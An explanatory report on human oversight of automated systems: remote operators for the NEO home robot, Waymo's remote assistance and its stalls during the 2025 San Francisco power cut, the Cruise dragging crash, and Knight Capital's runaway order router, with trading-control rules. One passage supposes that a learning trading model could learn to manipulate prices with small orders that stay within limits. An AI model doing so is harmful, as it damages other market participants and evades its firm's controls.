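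Safety standards for self-balancing robots are still being written. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that Melonee Wise, then chief product officer at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told an industry conference that the field did not yet have even a basic emergency stop. The proposal that ISO used as the starting point for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, explained that existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not cover self-balancing machines. By June 2026, the new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, had reached the committee draft stage. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028.

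China moved sooner, with a humanoid robot standard that covers emergency stops and force limits, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). The standard also requires a robot to default to a safe state if it loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation. The examples of a safe state are slowly lowering its arms and freezing in place, though a legged robot needs power even to freeze.

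Some manufacturers avoid the problem by using wheels instead of legs. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) put its factory humanoid, AIR, on wheels because they are more stable on a flat floor. Wheels work less well in homes, which have stairs and thresholds. The draft ISO standard doesn't cover household robots and refers instead to other standards such as ISO 13482.

### A household robot with a remote operator

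Customers who order NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, do so before knowing which tasks it will do entirely on its own. Its maker, 1X, opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, promised the first American deliveries in 2026 and deliveries to other countries from 2027. In August 2026, OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* noted that 1X had still not specified which functions would be fully autonomous at launch.

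NEO works by itself by default, but the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert" for a chore it can't yet do. The expert, an employee in the United States, wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the two cameras in the robot's head and guides its movements. 1X trains its model on these sessions, so the robot should need less help next time. Driverless taxi companies also employ remote staff, but 1X's staff see and operate the robot inside the customer's home.

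The arrangement gives the owner several jobs. smartMania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report from November 2026, explains that she has to set a time and then let the operator in by voice or phone. Lights on the robot's ears change colour while the operator is connected, so people in the room can tell that someone is watching. The owner can mark rooms that the robot may not enter, but then it can't clean them. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, though this doesn't hide other private things, such as letters on a table. She also has to decide whether to share data from her home, which 1X says is optional. She has to do some chores herself, since Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things.

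None of these jobs amounts to supervising the robot's movements. On its *NEO* page, 1X invites owners to leave a list of chores and come back to a cleaner home, so there may be nobody in the house to press a button while the robot works on its own. A remote operator does control the movements, but over a network connection and seeing only what the cameras show. In an early trial by journalists, with an operator in control throughout, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

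Physical safety therefore has to come mostly from the machine. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, less than half the average that Prather and Keller give, and it has a soft body and covered joints that can't pinch fingers. This approach resembles power and force limiting. But 1X also lists a top hand speed of 8 metres per second. At that speed, a hand travels 80 centimetres in a tenth of a second, before an operator or owner could react. Safety therefore depends heavily on how reliably the robot's controls keep it to lower speeds near people.

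The remote operators are probably not temporary. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, hopes for a fully autonomous robot, but Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X* reports him saying in August 2026 that remote operation will never disappear. Owners who don't want a stranger looking around their kitchen can put on a headset and control the robot themselves, though this may be no easier than doing the chore by hand.

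## Driverless taxis and their remote staff

A driverless taxi carries passengers through traffic without anyone approving its movements. Like a factory arm, it has to brake by itself, but remote staff help with confusing situations, such as a blocked lane. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. Its remote support works well when a few cars need help at once, but in December 2025 far too many sent requests at the same time.

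### How the car and the staff divide the decisions

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, cited the industry's definition of remote assistance in its reply, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Under that definition, remote assistance means giving a vehicle information or advice from a distance, while the vehicle's own system drives and decides how to follow a suggestion safely.

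Waymo's reply to Markey describes the same division. Suppose a parked truck blocks a taxi's lane:

1. The car's software finds the situation ambiguous and sends a request, but it stays in control of the car.
2. The request goes to a free member of staff with the right certification, who answers a question or suggests a path around the truck.
3. The software compares the suggestion with what its sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it. In an example that Waymo published, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.
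4. The staff member returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different car.

Waymo says its remote staff answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. The remote worker is closest to a consultant on the five-role scale. She isn't on the loop, because she doesn't watch any car between requests.

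The car's ability to reject advice is a limited safeguard. It works when the advice conflicts with something the sensors have detected, such as the cyclist. But a car often requests help because its software couldn't resolve the situation, so it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

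### Remote driving and monitors inside the car

In remote driving, a person steers, accelerates and brakes a car over a network. Tesla, which has run a taxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, permits this as a last resort. Tesla says in its reply that its staff normally give advice or simple commands, but can take direct control to move a car out of a dangerous position. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 miles per hour.

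The low limit makes sense because the remote driver sees the street after a delay. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and nearly 9 metres at 65. The delay matters less for advice about a blocked lane, provided the car checks that the advice still fits the scene.

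Waymo has a much narrower tool for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, staff had used the tool only in training.

A safety monitor sits in the car, watches the road throughout the trip and can intervene. Sims reported in February that Tesla's robotaxis still relied on a monitor in each vehicle (*Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*). Unlike remote staff, a monitor can notice a mistake that the car has not detected. But each car needs its own monitor, and Bainbridge's doubts about human vigilance apply to monitors too.

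### How many people for how many cars

Waymo's latest disclosed staffing figure is in *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports that, as of 17 February, about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one worker for every 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. About half the workers are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

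KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) says that Waymo employs 70 remote operators, but the company's figure covers only those on shift, so the total must be higher.

The fleet has grown since. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put it at roughly 4,000 cars in October and cited the news site Semafor for the plan in its title. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 people on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer per car because software improvements have reduced requests per mile. Outsiders can't check this because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help.

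### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. But the cars sometimes also sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. During this outage, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

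Driverless taxis stood waiting for replies from remote staff. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some blocked other robotaxis. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that staff might have to free certain cars before others could move. That is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

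Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. KQED reports that more than 1,500 cars stopped, but one car could have stopped several times. Waymo also says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. That is about one long stop for every four or five crossings, although ordinary congestion may have caused some.

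The company's telephone line for emergency services was overwhelmed too. City staff called it 31 times, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo counted 62 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. Its roadside crews and tow trucks handled most of them, but first responders had to move the car in two. At a city hearing in March, officials showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo's cars.

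Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It may not have acted entirely on its own initiative, since Lightsource reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called the company to ask for the cars' immediate removal. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That description fits, since such cars normally stop and ask for help when they are unsure.

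A car that has stopped to wait for an answer from remote staff is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can block other vehicles. If an ambulance is stuck behind it, staff have much less time to intervene. The day before the March hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin.

Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out, and it revised its emergency procedures. It told the hearing that it could now bring in more staff during major incidents, but it couldn't say how many it had added. It also wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software. Since 1 July 2026, a California law has required driverless car companies to staff a line where first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

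The software change gives the cars more autonomy because they now send fewer confirmation requests to remote staff. This shortens the queue but removes a check that Waymo once considered worthwhile. The effect on safety at junctions depends on how often a human answer used to prevent a mistake, and Waymo has not published that figure.

### Why one shared problem overwhelms the staff

The staffing calculation is simple. If $N$ cars each send $r$ requests an hour and each request takes $h$ hours to handle, the average number of busy staff is

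$$N \times r \times h$$

Take an invented fleet of 1,000 cars. Each sends one request every two hours, and each request takes one minute. Then

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{60} \approx 8.3$$

so the requests keep about 8 people busy. If every car suddenly sends ten times as many, they need about 83.

Even on an ordinary day, the company would want more than eight people, because requests bunch by chance. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of over a minute with nine staff and about three seconds with 12. Twelve would therefore seem more than enough on almost every day of the year.

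In the tenfold surge, those 12 people could answer 12 requests a minute while 83 came in. If every car stopped until it had an answer, nearly half the fleet would be stopped after ten minutes. Stopped cars send no new requests, so the queue would level off at about 850 cars. Each car would then wait more than an hour for an answer and drive for about 12 minutes before needing another.

Ordinary requests become easier to plan for as a fleet grows, as long as the cars' problems are independent. A fallen branch may block one car and a badly parked van another, but across a large fleet such events largely average out. With 1,000 cars and an average of 500 requests an hour, the hourly total would typically vary by about 22, or 4.5 per cent. With 10,000 cars, it would vary by only 1.4 per cent, so the company could keep proportionally fewer spare staff.

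A power cut gives every car in the area the same problem at once, so requests for help don't average out across the fleet. The fleet of 10,000 would need about 830 people in a tenfold surge, and a company that had cut its spare staff would fall further short. Trading programs that react to the same price can also overwhelm safeguards designed for one program at a time.

Sharing remote staff across cities helps, because a power cut in San Francisco doesn't create requests in Phoenix. Waymo says it can also provide more remote assistance when demand rises. But the fleet shares its software, so a bad update could cause trouble in every city at once. Keeping 70 extra people idle for a rare emergency is also expensive.

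The alternative is to reduce the number of questions. One person could confirm once that every signal in a district is dark, instead of answering each car separately. A company can also take cars off the road. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey in its reply that it reduces availability when its remote staff are stretched. Companies have to do this early, while the cars can still reach somewhere to park. In the hypothetical surge, 12 staff could support at most 144 moving cars.

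### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Two years before the power cut, an accident involving one driverless taxi had exposed a different weakness. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath.

The car then moved again because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to respond by pulling over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and she suffered serious injuries.

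Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and published their reports in January 2024. Exponent found that a side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop, but the software did not recognise that a person was under the car. The second movement lasted only seconds, so remote staff had almost no chance to prevent it. The first video clips they received showed the collision but not the dragging.

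By the next morning, Cruise employees knew about the dragging. They played a longer video to regulators that day but did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars endangered the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions. In 2024, it agreed to pay the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

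The safe response to a crash depends on the situation, as it does for the robots that can fall when they lose power. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars will also pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from a person. Pulling over is often right, because a car stopped in a fast lane may cause another crash, but it is safe only if the car can tell that nobody is underneath it.

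### When the car does not ask for help

Remote assistance depends on the car detecting that it has a problem. In several of Waymo's failures in 2026, the software appears to have carried on without detecting one.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The company paused freeway trips and recalled its fleet. It said in its recall filing that the cars might fail to recognise a construction zone, or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A car that doesn't recognise a closed lane will not send remote staff a question about it, and no remote worker is watching for mistakes, so hiring more people to answer questions would not have helped.

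Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway trips in July. In November, three of its cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The officers had no quick way to reach anyone who could direct the car, so they had to block it with their cruisers. The highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

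On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in its other markets. The ban limits in advance where the cars may go, so it works even when a car doesn't recognise a construction zone.

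The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two further recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, a problem the company was still working to fix. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer.

A software recall can correct thousands of cars without anyone visiting a garage. When Waymo cars drove into flooded roads in April, the company sent an interim update to the whole fleet the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). But cars running the same software also have the same defects, and regulators estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had this one.

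A recall also doesn't prove that the repair works. Waymo updated its cars in late 2025 to stop them passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the recorded violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. Waymo says it has received no citations for these violations since March.

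### What the safety figures cover

Waymo's published crash record is nevertheless good. In its February letter, the company reported that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Even if the true reduction were half that, it would prevent many injuries.

The comparison comes from Waymo and has several limits. At the average American rate, 127 million miles of driving would involve only one or two deaths, too few to support much of a conclusion about fatal crashes. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public only in late 2025, so most of those miles were probably on slower streets. A crash count also omits cases where a car blocks a fire truck or drives past road workers without hitting them, so it barely reflects the power cut and the construction-zone incidents in November.

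The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles is falling. The rate is the better guide to passenger safety, but the city's emergency services have to deal with the total number of accidents.

The figures also don't separate the software's contribution to safety from that of the remote staff. If staff rarely change what a car does, Waymo could probably add cars much faster than it adds staff without becoming less safe. If they often prevent mistakes, the safety record so far may depend on a ratio of staff to cars that the company doesn't plan to keep.

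## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading program that was not stopped in time

For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, a trading program at Knight Capital, an American brokerage and trading firm, bought and sold shares that neither the firm nor its customers had meant to trade. Unlike Waymo's cars, which stopped when they got no answer during the power cut, the program kept trading while staff tried to find the fault. The firm lost more than $460 million.

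*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the most detailed account of that morning. The order settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case against Knight, which accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

### What an order router does

The program, SMARS, was an automated order router, a program that sends customers' orders to stock exchanges and other trading venues. Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares. The router receives this "parent" order and checks where shares are available. It might send a "child" order for 400 shares to one exchange and another for 600 to a second. If only 300 of the 600 trade, it sends more child orders for the remaining 300. It has to keep a running total of the shares bought and stop at 1,000.

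Customers decided what to buy or sell, and SMARS followed fixed rules about where to send the pieces of each order, called child orders. It was not intelligent in today's sense, and was far less capable in general than a chatbot that can explain the stock market but can't place an order. It could lose far more money than such a chatbot, though, because it had a great deal of autonomy and agency. Nobody approved the child orders, and SMARS could trade on the exchanges in Knight's name. It usually accounted for one per cent or more of all trading in US-listed shares.

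### How an old function came back

Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the part that counted completed shares to an earlier point in the router's code. This meant that Power Peg, if activated, would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete. Nobody retested Power Peg after the change, and the defect did no damage for seven years because no order activated the function.

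The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code to handle these orders and meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" would send the order to the new programme if the server had the new code, but would still start Power Peg if the server had the old code.

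SMARS ran on eight servers, but a technician copied the new code to only seven. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and no one noticed the omission.

Knight had installed the code in stages, starting on 27 July, which is usually a sensible precaution. But the exchange's programme had not yet opened, so the new code presumably had no live orders to handle until 1 August, when it went into use on every server at once.

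### The morning of 1 August

The first signs of trouble appeared at about 8:01, as the router processed customer orders for early trading. A Knight system began sending a group of staff e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30.

Nobody acted on these messages. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The wording may not have helped, since a message that a long-abandoned function is disabled sounds harmless. Yet this was the best chance to prevent the loss, because staff could have taken the router out of service before it sent any faulty orders to the open market.

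When trading began, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders in rapid succession. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in the "33 Account", which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled customer order. But the account collected positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit or send alerts, and under heavy trading it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures.

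In the time condition, $t_{\text{notice}}$ was therefore short and $t_{\text{decide}}$ was very long. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

One of Knight's attempted repairs made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Going back to the previous version is a standard response when an update fails, but here the previous version contained the defect, so new orders carrying the flag started Power Peg on those servers too. If orders were spread evenly across all eight servers, up to eight times as many could have triggered the fault, although the SEC doesn't give the actual increase.

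### What each minute cost

The SEC's order gives these totals:

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Customer orders handled by Power Peg | 212 |
| Executions (completed trades) | Over 4 million |
| Shares traded | Over 397 million |
| Stocks | 154 |
| Duration | About 45 minutes |
| Loss | Over $460 million |

The announcement by the SEC (2013) describes "more than 4 million orders", but the SEC's order against Knight reports 4 million executions and says only that the router sent "millions" of orders. The number of executions can differ from the number of orders because one order may trade in several pieces or not at all.

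On average, the loss per minute was

$$\frac{\$460\text{ million}}{45} \approx \$10.2\text{ million}$$

so each five-minute delay cost about $51 million. The cost of any particular five minutes could have been well above or below this, especially after the failed repair. Knight also had to get rid of the shares afterwards, so the loss depended partly on later prices. When the router stopped, the firm had a net holding of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in the other 74.

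In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Other investors who traded those stocks got worse or better prices than they otherwise would have.

The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports that Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. Getco, a rival that had helped rescue Knight, merged with it in 2013. The SEC's $12 million penalty equalled what Knight had lost, on average, in about 70 seconds of the trading error.

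### Controls that would have acted sooner

A limit on the size of each order, a common safeguard, probably would have done little here. The average execution was only about 100 shares, so most child orders would have looked ordinary when checked one at a time. Yet Knight traded an average of nearly 1.9 million shares for each of 212 orders that the SEC describes as small.

A check on the running total would have caught this quickly. If a customer orders 500 shares and the router has already bought 500, the check blocks the next child order. This check has to run after the router, just before orders leave the firm. Knight had several controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but these couldn't catch an error the router introduced.

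A capital limit caps how much of its money a firm can risk. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, but reaching it did not block further orders. The final positions totaled $6.65 billion, counting both the shares held and those oversold. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect in less than a second.

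A limit that low might also have interrupted normal business, since the account had other uses. But even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds. The loss would have been about $7 million if it had been proportional to the size of the positions, and it might well have been less, because a smaller position moves prices less when the firm sells it.

Automatic shutdown can also depend on the number of trades. The router made nearly 1,500 trades a second on average, so a limit of 10,000 trades would have stopped it in about seven seconds. That limit is hard to choose for a program that normally trades so much, and a limit on trades per customer order would be easier to set. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a limit on profit and loss.

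Knight could have found the missed server before the market opened by using a program to compare the code on all eight servers, or by sending one small test order through each. Testing one server chosen at random would have missed the fault seven times out of eight.

Someone also needed the authority to disconnect the router without first finding the cause. Suppose Knight had told its staff to do this whenever unexplained positions passed $50 million. At the average rate, positions would have passed that limit after about 20 seconds. If someone had taken another minute to act, Knight would have lost roughly $14 million.

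Such a rule would sometimes stop a router that was working properly. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, including its customers' trades, so a mistaken halt could have delayed many orders. That may be why staff tried to repair the system while it ran. But a mistaken halt of a few minutes would almost certainly have cost much less than $10 million a minute, so when a fast system malfunctions for an unknown reason, it makes sense to stop it before investigating.

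### Rule 15c3-5

American law already required such controls. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. It applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar electronic system, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Its first requirements took effect in July 2011, more than a year before Knight's failure.

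The rule requires a firm to have controls "reasonably designed" to block two kinds of orders before they reach the market. The first are orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a pre-set credit or capital limit. The second are erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders that are too large or badly priced, whether individually or over a short period. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

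Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied with the rule, but they had mostly just listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" for complying, a drafting error that he didn't notice.

In October 2011, a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't take the opportunity to consider whether another system could send bad orders for a different reason.

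This was the first case the SEC brought under the rule. It shows the weakness of "reasonably designed" as a standard, because each firm has to work out for itself what could go wrong. A more detailed rule would have given Knight's staff specific controls to look for. The argument for a broad standard is that trading firms differ, and a firm that follows a fixed list may stop looking for dangers the list omits, much as Knight did with a list it had written itself.

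### The European rules

The European Union's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, sets general duties for firms that use trading algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6, turns them into detailed requirements. Several match the gaps at Knight closely:

| Gap at Knight | Requirement in RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| No second person checked the installation | A designated person reviews each material change beforehand, and the firm records who made and approved it |
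| The account's limit did not block orders | The firm automatically blocks orders that would endanger its own risk limits |
| Power Peg kept repeating orders | The system shuts off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person restarts it |
| The monitoring screen gave no alerts | Staff receive an alert within five seconds of the event |
| Staff had no guidance on disconnecting a system | The firm has arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and tests them every year |

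Firms must also set maximum order values and volumes, a permitted price range and a cap on the number of messages they send to an exchange. Before releasing an algorithm, they must limit how many stocks and venues it can trade and how large its positions can grow.

These requirements would have made Knight's failure much less likely, but not impossible. Reviewing a change beforehand doesn't reveal that a technician later missed a server. An alert after five seconds only starts the human response, and at Knight's average rate of loss, the firm would already have lost about $850,000 by then.

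RTS 6 also requires what traders call a kill switch. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue it uses. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2017) calls this function essential when an algorithm does not behave as expected, though its guidance indicates that firms don't have to connect everything to a single button.

Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse completed trades, and Knight's loss came from 4 million of those. It also doesn't stop a faulty program from sending new orders a moment later. To limit the damage, a firm has to cut off the program as well as cancel its outstanding orders.

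Exchanges can also help when a firm's own controls fail. The rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second. Venues must also be able to suspend a member and cancel its unexecuted orders. But each venue receives only some of a firm's orders, so a router that spreads orders across many venues could stay below every venue's limit while building up an enormous total position.

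### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Regulators' recent reviews suggest that the basic controls are now common, and that firms have more trouble testing and managing them than putting them in place. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Many had put these controls on an internal server that blocked orders breaching a limit, which is where Knight needed a control. Firms released new algorithms slowly, and some started with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

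The weaknesses were less visible. Some firms had out-of-date or unclear procedures for releasing software, or hadn't recorded who was responsible for a control. Some firms' simulated tests covered too few market conditions. Some compliance staff didn't understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. The FCA later confirmed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal attestations from two of the firms to make sure they improved.

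Ten firms are a small sample, and the FCA relied largely on their self-assessments, supporting documents and meetings. Knight's own staff had also been satisfied with its documents. The review is fairly good evidence that the controls exist, but weaker evidence that they would work in an emergency. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November the FCA told wholesale banks to strengthen their controls after failures led to unintended trading positions.

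EU supervisors reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 joint review. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their work, but practices varied and were "not always robust". In the briefing, which is not binding, ESMA tells firms to check the combined size of child orders against the parent order to prevent loops, the kind of fault that ruined Knight.

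It also distinguishes hard blocks from soft ones. A soft block warns the trader, who may override it, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022. A hard block stops the order, and traders cannot lift it themselves or get around it by splitting the order. Firms must have hard blocks, but they choose the limits, so a firm can follow the rule and still set a limit too high to protect it.

ESMA also rejected a common way of avoiding the rules. According to DAS INVESTMENT's *Algo-Trading*, many asset managers had an algorithm prepare a batch of orders and a person release them, often with one click, and argued that this was not algorithmic trading because a human was in the loop. ESMA's view is that if an algorithm sets an order's timing, price or quantity, the trading is algorithmic even if a person approves it. This seems right, since someone who releases hundreds of orders with one click is unlikely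 to have checked any of them.

### Machine learning in trading algorithms

ESMA applies the existing duties in MiFID II and RTS 6 to algorithms that use AI, although neither text specifically mentions it. It treats retraining a machine-learning component as a change that may require new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. Firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and their compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work.

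These systems are harder to test than Knight's router was. Power Peg followed fixed rules, so a single test in 2005 could have shown that it no longer stopped. A model that retrains every night may behave differently the next morning, and a test from last month is of little use in predicting how.

Limits on orders and capital don't have this problem because they are outside the model, like the safety controller on a robot arm. They could restrain a learning algorithm, or one of the language-model agents that now trade in retail brokerage accounts, as well as they could have restrained SMARS. But they don't catch bad trades that stay within the limits. For example, a model could learn to manipulate prices with small orders, which is why RTS 6 also requires firms to monitor their trading for signs of market abuse.

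There is little public evidence of how well firms control machine learning in practice. ESMA's briefing gives recommendations on the subject but no figures on compliance, and the FCA's 2025 review doesn't assess it separately.

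## Citigroup, 2022: a trader who overrode the warnings

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders worth $444 billion. The trader dismissed hundreds of warnings about the orders with one click. Citigroup's trading algorithm then correctly followed the mistaken instructions, unlike Knight's router, which had sent orders that nobody wanted. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and it lost $48 million.

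Two British regulators investigated, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the order almost minute by minute, while the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers four years of weaknesses in the bank's trading controls.

### Fifty-eight million in the wrong field

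A client had asked to sell futures on a global share index. The deal would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in prices, so the trader set out to sell some of the index's European shares to offset part of the risk. A spreadsheet tool for building a "basket" of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the bank's order-management system.

The system had two fields for the size of a basket, one for its value in dollars and one for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million, the intended dollar value, into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket was more than 7,600 times too large. It contained orders for 349 stocks in 13 countries.

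Several fields on the screen displayed the basket's true value, but the trader checked only one, which multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 instead. The field read −58,000,000, and the trader expected to see 58 million. An error message would have given the trader a reason to look at another field.

### 711 warnings in one window

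At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. Reading them all would have meant scrolling through 40 screens. The trader could override 646 of them, called soft blocks, but not the other 65, called hard blocks. The pop-up offered two options, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down.

The most important warning was at the bottom of the list. The basket had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million on its total value, but the warning listed the total as unavailable for lack of market data, although other fields on the trader's screen displayed it correctly.

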